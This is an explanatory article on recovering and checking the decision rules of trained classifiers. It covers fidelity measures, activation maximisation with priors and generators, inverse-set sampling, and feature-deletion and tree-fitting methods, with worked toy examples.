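# Recovering a trained model's decision rule from generated examples, and checking that the rule is real

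## What does it mean to recover the rule a trained model uses?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs, or molecules into toxic and harmless. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers through layers of simple arithmetic units controlled by many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers gather inputs that already carry the correct class (labelled data), and a training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. The finished network may classify very well, but its weights contain no written rule that a person could read and check.

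Rule recovery is the attempt to state briefly what makes a network assign an input to a given class. One way is to search by computer for inputs that the network places in the class with high confidence, look for what they have in common, and propose that pattern as the rule. The proposed rule may be wrong, and much of the difficulty is finding out whether it is.

The network's confidence takes two numerical forms. For an input $x$ and each class $c$, the network first computes a class score $S_c(x)$, also known as the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one counts more strongly towards the class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

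$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

With two classes and scores of 5 and 2, the first class gets a probability of about 95%. If the second score drops to −2, the first class's probability rises to 99.9%, although its own score has not changed. A search for images with a high class probability can therefore succeed just by lowering the other classes' scores. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, searched for images with a high class score instead. They also tried searching for a high probability, but the resulting images were less distinct.

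### Three rules and three comparisons

Suppose someone draws coloured shapes and labels each drawing "yes" if it contains a red square and "no" otherwise. By accident, every red square in the training drawings is large, and no other large shape in them is red. Suppose a network trained on these drawings learns to output "yes" for anything large and red, which gives the right label for every training drawing. An investigator looks at inputs that the network scores highly, sees red squares, and reports that the network detects red squares.

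There are three rules in this story. The labelling rule, "contains a red square", assigned the labels in the training data. The learned rule, "contains something large and red", is the one the trained network follows on a stated set of inputs. A learned rule exists whether or not anyone can put it simply, and for many networks perhaps nobody can. The recovered rule is a readable statement that someone proposes as a description of the learned rule, in this case the investigator's report, "contains a red square". Size is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in the training data without being part of the labelling rule.

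Four kinds of drawing show where the rules part.

| Drawing | Labelling rule | Learned rule | Recovered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red square | yes | yes | yes |
| Small red square | yes | no | yes |
| Large red circle | no | yes | no |
| Large blue square | no | no | no |

The training drawings include no small red squares or large red circles, so all three rules give the same answers on the training data.

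Comparing the recovered rule with the learned rule tests the explanation. The explanation fails here because it wrongly describes how the network treats small red squares and large red circles. Comparing the learned rule with the labelling rule tests the training, which also failed on the same two kinds of drawing. Developers make this second comparison whenever they measure a network's accuracy on fresh labelled data.

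The recovered rule and the labelling rule agree on every possible drawing, but their agreement is not evidence about the network. They agree only because the investigator's error cancelled out the error in training. A more careful investigator who reported "large and red" would have described the network exactly but failed this comparison. A match between the two rules therefore doesn't show that the training and the explanation both went right, though a mismatch does show that at least one of them went wrong, without showing which.

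The mistake is easy to make because the labelling rule is often the only one of the three that anybody knows for certain. Researchers who build an artificial dataset know its labelling rule and can use it as an answer key, but it describes the network's behaviour only to the extent that the network learned it.

### Fidelity

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe the aim of rule extraction as a description that people can understand and that "classifies instances in the same way as the network". The usual measure of success is fidelity. Take $n$ inputs, run both the network $f$ and the recovered rule $r$ on each of them, and work out the share on which the two agree:

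$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x_i \text{ with } r(x_i) = f(x_i)}{n}$$

This formula does not use the correct labels. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) review 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. They reserve "accuracy" for agreement between the extracted rules and the correct labels, and "fidelity" for agreement between the rules and the network.

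A rule's fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. In the invented case, the rule "red square" has a fidelity of 100% on the training drawings but 50% on a set with equal numbers of the four kinds in the table. Fidelity also depends on the balance of classes. If a network answers "yes" to one input in a hundred, the rule "always no" has a fidelity of 99%, even though it ignores the input.

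Craven and Shavlik give figures for all three comparisons. They trained small networks on four datasets and extracted a decision tree from each network. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the input whose answers lead to a class. They then ran both the network and the tree on test examples they had not used in training.

| Task | Network against labels | Tree against network (fidelity) | Tree against labels |
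|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 94.1% | 81.8% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the copying of a gene begins) | 90.6% | 85.7% | 87.6% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 95.9% | 90.8% |

In the promoter row, the tree agrees with the labels more often than with the network it is supposed to describe. The task has only two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. We can therefore use the published figures to calculate how much their mistakes overlap. The network is wrong on 9.4% of the examples. The tree makes the same mistake on about 3.8% of all examples and is right on the other 5.6%, so it reproduces only about 40% of the network's errors. The same calculation for heart disease gives about 90%.

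A network makes errors where its learned rule disagrees with the labels, so a good description of the network should reproduce those errors. On those examples that a tree gets right, it is describing promoters rather than the network. The numbers are small (9.4% of 468 examples is about 44), so the evidence is limited, but the trees differ more than one would guess from their fidelity figures of 85.7% and 94.1%.

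High fidelity also doesn't establish how the network works internally, because two quite different procedures have 100% fidelity to each other if they give the same answer to every input. This doesn't matter for predicting what the network will do, but finding out how it does it requires looking at its internal units, as much of the rule-extraction literature does.

### One prediction or a whole class

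Many explanations of neural networks cover only a single answer. A well-known example is the saliency map presented by Simonyan and colleagues. For one photograph, they calculate how much a slight change in each pixel would change the class score, and they display the pixels with the largest effect. For a drawing of a large red square, the map would presumably highlight the square. That result is equally consistent with the rules "red square", "large and red" and "square", so we could not predict from it how the network would classify the next drawing.

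The same paper contains a technique of the other type, in which the computer builds an image from scratch to get a high score for a class. The image is not tied to any particular photograph, and the paper presents it as a picture of the class as the network has stored it. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls explanations of individual predictions local and explanations of the network as a whole global. It treats the difference as a matter of degree, with explanations of groups of similar inputs in between.

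An if-then rule may explain a model only locally. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, point to two methods, LORE and Anchors, that produce rules valid only in the neighbourhood of one input. This matters when different inputs can belong to the same class for different reasons. Suppose a network outputs "yes" for large red shapes and also for anything striped. An explanation of its output for one large red square can be correct without mentioning stripes, but a recovered rule for the class must include them because it has to cover every input that the network puts there.

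### Why generate inputs at all

The simplest way to find out which features a network uses to recognize a class is to sort a dataset by the network's score for that class and inspect the highest-scoring examples. Sometimes no dataset is available, because a hospital or company may share a trained network but not the patient records or customer files used to train it.

Even when the data are available, the highest-scoring examples can be hard to interpret. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) considered looking at the top examples for single units inside a network. They noted that this method leaves open how many examples to keep, how to combine them, and which parts of each one made the unit respond. Real inputs contain many things unrelated to the class. The ten highest-scoring photographs of dogs may all show grass, and an observer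 cannot tell by looking whether the grass raised the score. An input built by searching for a high score should contain mostly what raises the score.

In the invented case, the training drawings include no small red square, so studying them cannot show whether size matters to the network. To find out, somebody has to draw one and run the network on it.

Because of this freedom, a generated example, meaning an input that such a search has produced, may be unlike any input the network receives in use. The network's response to it may then have no bearing on how it treats real inputs. A pattern is an artefact if it comes from the search, from the person reading the results, or from behaviour that real inputs never trigger.

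### Where the methods come from

Running a network backwards is about as old as back-propagation, the training method behind modern networks. Back-propagation calculates how the network's error would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, observed that nearly the same calculation shows how the error would change with each input value. This makes it possible to hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the network produces a chosen output. He used this method on a much simplified version of NETtalk, a network that turned written text into speech sounds, to try to spell words from their sounds.

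Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, independently developed the idea for continuous networks with any number of layers and recommended it as a tool for examining them. They also noted that the answer is not unique, since different starting points lead to different inputs. Linden (1992) gave a short history of the subject in the newsgroup post *Re: Network Inversion* and credited Williams with the earliest publication he had found. He added that inversion makes it easy to produce counterexamples close to the border between two classes. A person can label these correctly and add them to the training data, which moves the border. This is a way to find and repair places where the learned rule departs from the labelling rule.

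El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first rule-extraction method to 1988. Several early methods searched through combinations of conditions for rules that held in a trained neural network. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) instead treated extraction as a learning problem, in which an algorithm can give the network any number of inputs and learn from its outputs.

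TREPAN, the algorithm behind the decision trees in the table above, first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. It then grows the tree one question at a time, adding each question at the point where the tree disagrees with the network on the most inputs (the share of inputs reaching that point, multiplied by one minus the fidelity there). Few training examples reach the lower branches, so TREPAN generates more. It draws a random value for each feature, consistent with the answers higher up the tree, and has the network classify the result. In the published experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, to choose each question. It models the distribution of each feature separately, so some generated examples may combine values that no real patient or DNA sequence would have.

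*Neural network explanation using inversion* (Saad and Wunsch, 2006) combined inversion with rule extraction. Its algorithm, HYPINV, computes inputs that produce a desired output and uses them to build rules in the form of hyperplanes, which are conditions on whether a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. It can reach any fidelity the user asks for, but higher fidelity requires more complicated rules. This is a limitation if the aim is a sentence somebody can read, because a person may understand a weighted sum of three measurements but not one of ten thousand pixels. The early methods also dealt with small networks. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) tabulated 14 extraction algorithms, only one of which was for deep networks, meaning those with more than two hidden layers.

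Erhan and colleagues gave the search for strong responses its present name, activation maximisation. The method looks for an input that makes a chosen unit or class score as large as possible. Williams had described its central step 23 years earlier, which is to follow the gradient in the space of inputs while the weights stay fixed, but he was aiming for a specified output rather than the largest possible one. Erhan and colleagues believed their technique was new. Simonyan and colleagues then applied it to the classes of a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. This was straightforward because a network trained on labelled data has an output unit for each class, so they didn't need to discover which unit stood for what.

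Activation maximisation, however, produces an image. Erhan and colleagues remarked that the method seems to produce features, and that people must then decide which examples would fit them. TREPAN and HYPINV state a rule that one can run on new inputs and score for fidelity, whereas a person or another program still has to state the rule for a generated image.

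## How are inputs that strongly activate a class generated?

Finding an input that a network scores highly is an optimisation problem. For a class $c$ it reads:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\, S_c(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\right]$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the input becomes less realistic, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A penalty is one kind of prior, which is any constraint that keeps generated examples close to realistic inputs. Simonyan and colleagues used a very simple penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours but doesn't restrict how the pixels are arranged.

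### Gradient ascent

The usual method is gradient ascent, which improves a starting input $x_0$, often random noise, in many small steps. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros because they had trained their network on photographs whose pixel values were centred on zero. They then added the average training photograph to the result.

At each step, the computer runs the network on the current input and uses back-propagation to calculate the gradient, which lists the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. With the weights fixed, it then moves all the pixels a short distance in the direction that improves the objective:

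$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \left[\, \nabla_x S_c(x_t) - \lambda \nabla_x R(x_t) \,\right]$$

The investigator chooses a small step size $\eta$. The search stops when the objective no longer rises, or after a set number of steps. It usually ends at a local maximum, an input that no small change can improve, although a very different input may score higher. The method also needs inputs that can change by small amounts, such as pixel values. The bonds of a molecule and the letters of a DNA sequence are discrete, so they need other kinds of search.

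### The linear case

For example, a model with two input features and no hidden layers might have the score $S(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + b$, where $b$ is a constant called the bias. The search allows only inputs of length at most 1 ($x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$). The gradient of $S$ is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step reaches (0.3, 0.4), which scores $2.5 + b$, and the second reaches (0.6, 0.8), which scores $5 + b$. A third step would reach (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5, and scaling it back to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

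No permitted input scores higher than (0.6, 0.8). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w \cdot x$ is at most the length of $w$ times the length of $x$, here $5 \times 1$, with equality only when $x$ points in the same direction as $w$. The generated input is therefore the weight vector (3, 4) divided by its length, so its entries show that the second feature counts a third more than the first.

Even in a model this simple, however, what the generated input shows about the weights depends on the constraint. If each feature can instead take any value from 0 to 1, as pixel brightness does, the highest-scoring input is (1, 1), with a score of $7 + b$. That input shows that both weights are positive but not how they differ.

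In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so the generated image doesn't show a single set of weights. Instead, it accumulates many small adjustments, each based on the gradient at that step.

### Score or probability

Most researchers maximise the class score alone, so that the search gains nothing by lowering the other scores. But the predicted class depends on how the scores compare, so ignoring the other scores can matter a good deal for rule recovery.

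Suppose the linear model above gives the score of class A, and class B has the weights (3, −4) and the same bias. The first feature raises both scores equally, so it never affects which class wins. Maximising A's score still produces (0.6, 0.8), in which the first feature is prominent. Maximising A's probability means maximising the difference between the scores, $8x_2$, and this produces (0, 1). The first result shows what raises A's score, and the second shows what makes the model choose A over B. An investigator who wants a rule that predicts the model's choices needs the second. (A yes-or-no classifier with only one output score avoids the problem, since its probability rises and falls with that score.)

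The choice between maximising a class's score and its probability also matters for similar classes in real networks. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) generated images for the classes "Indian elephant" and "African elephant". Maximising the scores produced two sets of images that were almost indistinguishable. Maximising the probabilities produced distinctive patterns that they could not yet fully interpret. Using the probability seems to give images that better separate similar classes but are harder to recognise.

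Maximising probabilities also makes the search harder. With two classes, the gradient of $P_A$ is $P_A(1 - P_A)$ times the gradient of $S_A - S_B$. At a probability of 99.9% that factor is about 0.001, so the input almost stops changing. The factor is just as small at 0.1%, so the search also starts slowly from an input that the network confidently puts in the other class. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor $P_A$, which fixes the slow start, but the search still slows down as $P_A$ approaches 1.

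### Smoothness penalties and random transformations

A search that isn't constrained to realistic images tends to produce patterns that look like noise to a person but score very highly, because natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images. A penalty on squared pixel values does little to help because it ignores how the pixels are arranged. For example, a fine black-and-white chequerboard receives the same penalty as an image whose left half is black and right half is white.

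Total variation, a common smoothness penalty, does separate them. In its simplest form it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

If black is 0 and white is 1, a chequerboard of 100 by 100 pixels has a total variation of 19,800, and the half-black image has a total variation of 100. However, the penalty suppresses real detail as well as noise. If the network recognises an animal by its fine fur, a strong smoothness penalty will remove the fur from the generated example.

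Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each gradient calculation, so a pattern survives only if it scores well in many positions. This removes patterns that depend on an exact alignment of pixels. It would also tend to hide a rule that depends on position, such as "has a mark in the top left corner".

Recent work still combines these techniques. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise, penalises squared pixel values and total variation, and transforms the image at every step. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, first adjust a random image until the network gives every class about the same probability. They then maximise one class's score, using a smoothness penalty and random transformations.

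Tagade and Rumbelow also tested whether their generated images activate the network's internal units in the same way as photographs. For 11 classes, they averaged the units' activity over 100 photographs of the class, then computed the rank correlation between that average and the activity for the generated image. The correlation averaged 0.54, compared with 0.50 for single photographs of the same class. For the three classes they illustrate, it was between 0.53 and 0.61, while images from a widely used older method reached 0.22 to 0.33. These results are encouraging, but they had tuned their transformations for this measure, which favours their method in the comparison. A high correlation also doesn't mean that an image is natural, because an image that blends typical parts of many photographs could come closer to the average than any real photograph does.

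*VITAL* (2025) replaces simple penalties with a comparison against real images. It adjusts the generated image until the features it produces inside the model have the same distribution as those produced by real images. In two user studies, people found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods, although some images look more like paintings than photographs.

### Learned image generators

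Nguyen and colleagues let a second network supply the realism. Their generator $G$ takes a list of numbers, called a code, and turns it into an image. An earlier team had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the internal activity of CaffeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, while a further network tried to tell its output from real photographs. The search now looks for the best code $y$ instead of the best pixels:

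$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\, S_c(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \,\right]$$

The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code, while both networks stay fixed. Because the search can reach only images that $G$ can produce, a weight as small as $\lambda = 0.005$ was enough when combined with limits that kept each number in the code within its normal range.

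The images looked far more like photographs than earlier ones, so Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of each picture came from the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. To make the altered classes, they cut photographs into quarters and rearranged them for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then used the same generator on all three classifiers. The examples for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and blurred detail.

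This is good evidence that the generator does not impose whole objects or natural colours on every class, but weaker evidence about the contents of a scene. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a generated lawn mower stands on grass, we can be more confident that the network has learned to use the grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers often stand on grass, so it might add grass by itself, and none of the three alterations tests for that.

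The images got worse the more the classifier's design differed from CaffeNet's, so a poor image may reflect that mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so the clearest image need not be the one that activates the unit most.

### Diffusion models guided by a classifier

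A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, usually guided by a text prompt. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, with a procedure in which the starting noise and the encoded prompt completely determine the image. The gradient can therefore pass back from the classifier through all the stages. The search adjusts the starting noise and the encoded prompt, and can change the encoded prompt separately for each stage, so it can reach images that no ordinary prompt describes.

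Augustin and colleagues used the method to find errors in a classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They started from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, and searched for images on which this classifier was confident of the class and a conventional classifier was not. The search produced spoons lying on wooden tables for "wooden spoon" and stone bridges for "steel arch bridge". They then found real photographs of the same kinds, and the CLIP classifier made the same mistakes on them, so the pattern did not come from the diffusion model alone. The classifier also labelled 14% of the standard test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

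However, the search inherits the diffusion model's defects. Some generated images have the misshapen hands and feet typical of Stable Diffusion. In one case, the search was meant to turn a photograph into one of a Clumber, a breed of dog. The diffusion model did not associate the word with a dog and generated a person, and the search did not correct the error. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss a weakness of the classifier if it involves a concept the diffusion model has not learned.

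*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over the words of the prompt instead. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, and the gradient from the classifier changes which words the language model fills in. Unlike most methods, it maximises the logarithm of the class probability. The search takes about ten minutes per class and produces a list of readable words as well as images.

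They compared the optimised words with the plain class name, which requires no search. They made 100 images of each of 30 classes, using either the class name or the optimised words, and measured how strongly the images activated the target. Half of the classes were labelled "core", for features that belong to the object, and half "spurious", for incidental features such as the background. For the core classes, the class name scored 86.4 and the optimised words 87.9. For the spurious classes, the scores were 43.1 and 63.0.

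Where a network recognises the object itself, the search added almost nothing to what Stable Diffusion draws from the class name alone. In those cases, a realistic picture of the class is no evidence of what the network has learned. The search seems to have been informative mainly where the network relied on something incidental, though scores varied so much between classes that 15 classes are too few to show how large the gain is. The search also depended on an extra training term that Carnemolla and colleagues added to keep it stable. Without that term, the average over both groups fell from 75.4 to 11.8, so a weak result from such a long chain of models may just mean that the search failed.

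### Noise or a generic picture

Every prior faces the same dilemma. If it is too weak, the search returns noise that activates the class. If it is too strong, the search returns a convincing image whose pattern may have come from the prior. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this a precise form. Let $p(x)$ be the probability distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the score under study. They look for the distribution $q$ that stays as close to $p$ as possible while its average score reaches a chosen level. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.) The solution is:

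$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

A higher target for the average score requires a larger $\beta$. Taking logarithms shows that the most probable image under $q$ maximises $s(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$. This is the objective from the start of the section, with $-\log p(x)$ as the penalty and $1/\beta$ as its weight.

An invented example shows how severe the dilemma can be. Suppose there are only three kinds of image, with the natural frequencies and scores given here.

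| Kind of image | Natural frequency | Score | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph without the feature | 99% | 0 | 40% | almost 0% |
| Photograph with the feature | 1% | 5 | 60% | 0.1% |
| Noise-like pattern | one in a trillion | 20 | 0.02% | 99.9% |

At $\beta = 1$, most samples are photographs that show the feature. At $\beta = 2$, nearly all are noise, even though noise was extremely rare to begin with. But if the prior gives a kind of image zero probability, no value of $\beta$ will produce it, however strongly the network responds to it.

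The true distribution of natural images is unknown, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a diffusion model. They guide generation with the activity of the unit under study instead of a text prompt, so the pattern that activates the unit need not be described in words. The method is still limited to images the diffusion model can generate.

### Why one maximum is not enough

Even a perfectly realistic maximiser is only one of the many inputs in a class. In the linear example, suppose the model outputs "yes" whenever the score is at least $4 + b$. The input (0, 1) reaches that score with none of the first feature, and (0.96, 0.28) reaches it with little of the second. Somebody who looked only at the maximiser, (0.6, 0.8), would propose the overly narrow rule that a "yes" needs a good amount of both features.

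Classes with varied photographs cause a similar problem in image networks. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that some of their generated examples showed patches of fur instead of a whole dog, or a school bus at the edge of the picture. They took five such classes, moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into separate new classes, and trained a network again. Examples generated for the new classes showed whole objects. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs showed the standard view, so the earlier generated examples apparently reflected the training data.

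One remedy is to restart the search from many different inputs. This is easy, but separate searches often end at nearly the same image. Another is to start from the averages of different groups of training photographs, which requires access to those photographs.

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, drop the search for a maximum altogether. They define the inverse set of a unit as all the realistic inputs whose activation $f(x)$ lies between two chosen values:

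$$z_1 \le f(x) \le z_2$$

In the linear example, the inverse set for scores from $4 + b$ to $5 + b$ is a thin slice at the edge of the circle of permitted inputs, with (0, 1) and (0.96, 0.28) at its two ends. For a deep network no one can write the set down, so Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán try to cover it with samples. They use an image generator $G$ of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues used, and look for codes $c_1, \dots, c_n$ whose images differ as much as possible:

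$$\max_{c_1,\dots,c_n} \sum_{i,j} \lVert E(G(c_i)) - E(G(c_j)) \rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad z_1 \le f(G(c_i)) \le z_2 \text{ for every } i$$

$E$ consists of the early layers of a trained classifier and turns each image into 4,096 numbers. Comparing these numbers works better than comparing pixels, because a tiny shift of an object changes many pixels. Solving the problem for hundreds of images at once would take too much time and memory, so the program first searches for ten images, called seeds, and stops as soon as all ten are inside the range. This takes about four minutes. The program then takes small steps from the seeds, which push new images away from each other and from the previous ones, and keeps the new images that remain in the range. About 85 steps bring the total from 10 to 500.

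Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán applied this to CaffeNet's "volcano" class at six levels of activation. Volcanoes appeared at both the highest and lowest levels, but the high-scoring images had much more lava and smoke. Some images showed lava flowing through water with no volcano visible. One might propose from these samples that lava and smoke raise the score and that a mountain is not required, which one could not tell from a single picture of an erupting volcano. This hypothesis comes from looking at the images, so it would still need testing.

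The choice of activation range can change what a unit appears to detect. Other researchers had identified one unit inside CaffeNet as a face detector. Samples with activations between 170 and 200 were mostly human faces, but dog faces with fur appeared between 260 and 300. Searching only for the maximum might have led researchers to describe the unit as a dog-face detector and miss the many human faces that also activate it.

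Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán measure diversity as the average distance between samples. Their volcano samples scored 5.58, against 4.82 for an earlier sampling method. But their program is designed to increase that distance, so the score does not show how much of the inverse set the samples cover. The samples also do not show how common each kind of image is, because the program pushes images apart and may produce a rare kind as often as a common one.

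The distribution that Zhou and colleagues propose accounts for how often images occur naturally, so common kinds of image appear more often than rare ones with the same score. They also show a drawback of selecting natural images by a fixed cutoff. Higher scores are usually rarer, so most of the selected images score only just above the cutoff, and changing it slightly can replace many of them. These images are poor examples of what is typical of a class, but they are useful for finding its limits because they show how little is enough for the network to give a high score.

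## How is a readable rule derived from the generated inputs?

A rule has to cover inputs that nobody has generated, so an investigator usually generates many examples, from different starting points and at different levels of the score, and lists the features that most of them share. The investigator then does the same for the other classes. In the invented coloured-shapes case, suppose every drawing generated for "yes" has a large red square and a dark border. If the drawings generated for "no" also have a dark border, the border does not separate the classes and probably comes from the search or the prior.

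That leaves "contains a large red square" as the candidate rule. Someone who has never seen the network should be able to apply the rule to a new drawing, so "large" needs a measurement. The investigator then changes one condition at a time and checks the score. The score stays high when the square becomes a circle but not when the square shrinks, so the investigator drops "square" from the rule and keeps "large".

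Listing the shared features is the least exact of these steps. Researchers have read some rules directly from generated graphs, where they can count the nodes and links, but two people may describe the same generated photograph quite differently.

### Deleting conditions: a worked example

Suppose each input has three features, A, B and C, which are either present or absent, and a model computes this score:

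$$S = 4\,[A \text{ and } B] + 6\,[C] - 3$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The model outputs "yes" when the score is above zero. A search for the highest-scoring input finds the one with all three features, which scores 4 + 6 − 3 = 7. With a single score, the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-S})$, which is 0.999 here. An investigator who sees A, B and C together in such a confident example will naturally propose the rule "A and B and C".

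There are only eight possible inputs, so we can check the proposal against all of them.

| Features present | Score | Probability of "yes" | Model | "A and B and C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0.047 | no | no |
| A | −3 | 0.047 | no | no |
| B | −3 | 0.047 | no | no |
| C | 3 | 0.953 | yes | no |
| A, B | 1 | 0.731 | yes | no |
| A, C | 3 | 0.953 | yes | no |
| B, C | 3 | 0.953 | yes | no |
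| A, B, C | 7 | 0.999 | yes | yes |

The proposed rule agrees with the model on four of the eight, a fidelity of 50%. The rule "always yes" would agree on five.

To find a better rule, the investigator starts from the maximum and deletes one feature at a time. The score falls to 3 without A, to 3 without B and to 1 without C, so all three features contribute to it. But the output is still "yes" each time, so no single feature is necessary. This refutes "A and B and C" but doesn't show which rule should replace it, because "at least two of the three" and "A or B or C" would also give "yes" in all three cases.

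Deleting two features at a time separates these possibilities. C alone scores 3, a "yes", while A alone and B alone each score −3, a "no". So C is enough by itself, and A and B are enough together but not separately. The rule is "(A and B) or C". Deleting all three features also gives a "no" (−3), as the rule predicts, so the rule agrees with the model on all eight inputs.

An investigator who records how far the score drops, and not only the answer, can also see which parts of the input act together. Deleting A or B alone lowers the score by 4 points, but deleting both also lowers it by 4 rather than 8, so A and B raise the score only as a pair. Deleting A and C lowers it by 10, the sum of their separate drops, so C adds the same amount with or without A.

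Testing every combination of deletions soon becomes impractical. With 20 conditions, there are 20 single deletions and 190 pairs, but over a million combinations. Testing only singles and pairs is not always enough. If a model outputs "yes" when any one of three features is present, an input with all three will keep getting a "yes" until all three are deleted.

It takes less computation to delete features one at a time, restoring any whose deletion changes the answer to "no". The remaining features are sufficient for a "yes", and removing any one of them would change the answer. In the example, trying the features in the order A, B, C leaves only C, and trying them in the order C, A, B leaves A and B. Two passes of three deletions each therefore find both halves of the rule. But with more features, one can't be sure that the passes have found every alternative.

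To remove something from a real photograph, the investigator has to put something else in its place, and a grey patch or a blur may itself change the score. If several different replacements change the score in a similar way, the removed feature is more likely to be responsible.

### What the maximum leaves out

The highest-scoring input in the example contains both alternatives because each adds to the score, so it looks like a list of requirements. Maximisation alone also fails to show several other kinds of condition.

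Generated inputs may not reveal a rule's threshold. Suppose a model's score is the number of stripes in an image minus 3.5, and it answers "yes" when the score is positive, so four stripes are enough. A search for the highest score will add stripes until the image is full. The result shows that stripes matter but not how many the model needs. The investigator can find that number by removing stripes one at a time until the answer changes.

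A rule may also require a value in a middle range. If $x$ is the average brightness of an image, from 0 to 1, a model with the score $1 - 100(x - 0.5)^2$ outputs "yes" for any brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. The maximum has a brightness of exactly 0.5, which would fit "at least 0.5" and "at most 0.5" equally well. The investigator has to move the brightness in both directions to see the score fall on both sides. (Somebody once hid a middle-range rule in a digit classifier as a puzzle for other researchers.)

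It is harder to notice when a rule requires a feature to be absent. If a model outputs "yes" for inputs that have A and lack D, the input that maximizes "yes" will lack D, but it will also lack many irrelevant features. Deleting features from that input can't reveal that D matters, because D is already absent. The investigator has to add features instead, and the examples generated for other classes are a good source of candidates.

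Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, found a rule of this kind in a small network that identifies three species of iris from their measurements. They expressed the network's behaviour as conditions on its internal units. None of these conditions was specific to versicolor. The rule for versicolor required five conditions, all typical of the other two species, to be false.

### Fitting rules to the model's answers

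An investigator can have a program run the model on many inputs and fit a readable rule to the outputs, instead of deleting features by hand. In TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm from the 1990s, the rule is a decision tree.

A simple tree of this kind would recover the rule in the three-feature example. The best first question is whether C is present, since all four inputs with C are "yes" and three of the four without it are "no". With that question alone, the tree agrees with the model on seven of the eight inputs. The one disagreement is on the branch without C, so the algorithm adds a question about A there and then, for inputs that have A, a question about B. The finished tree agrees with the model on all eight inputs.

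It can do so only because the eight inputs include some that the model rejects. If they were all inputs that maximize the model's score, they would all contain A, B and C and all get the answer "yes", so no question could divide them. Such programs therefore use inputs from across the whole range of each feature, not only those with high scores.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) fits a list of if-then rules instead of a tree. Each rule joins several conditions with "and" and assigns a weight to a class. An input gets the class with the highest total weight among the rules that apply to it, or a default class if none apply. A genetic algorithm starts with 100 candidate lists and rates each by the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. It then makes new lists by combining good ones and altering them at random, and repeats this for 200 generations. A second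 version also gives better ratings to lists with fewer conditions.

Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on small networks for three medical datasets. For networks trained on the 95% of diabetes records with the least extreme values, the preference for short lists reduced the average number of conditions from about 197 to 10, while accuracy on similar test records fell only from 72.1% to 71.3%.

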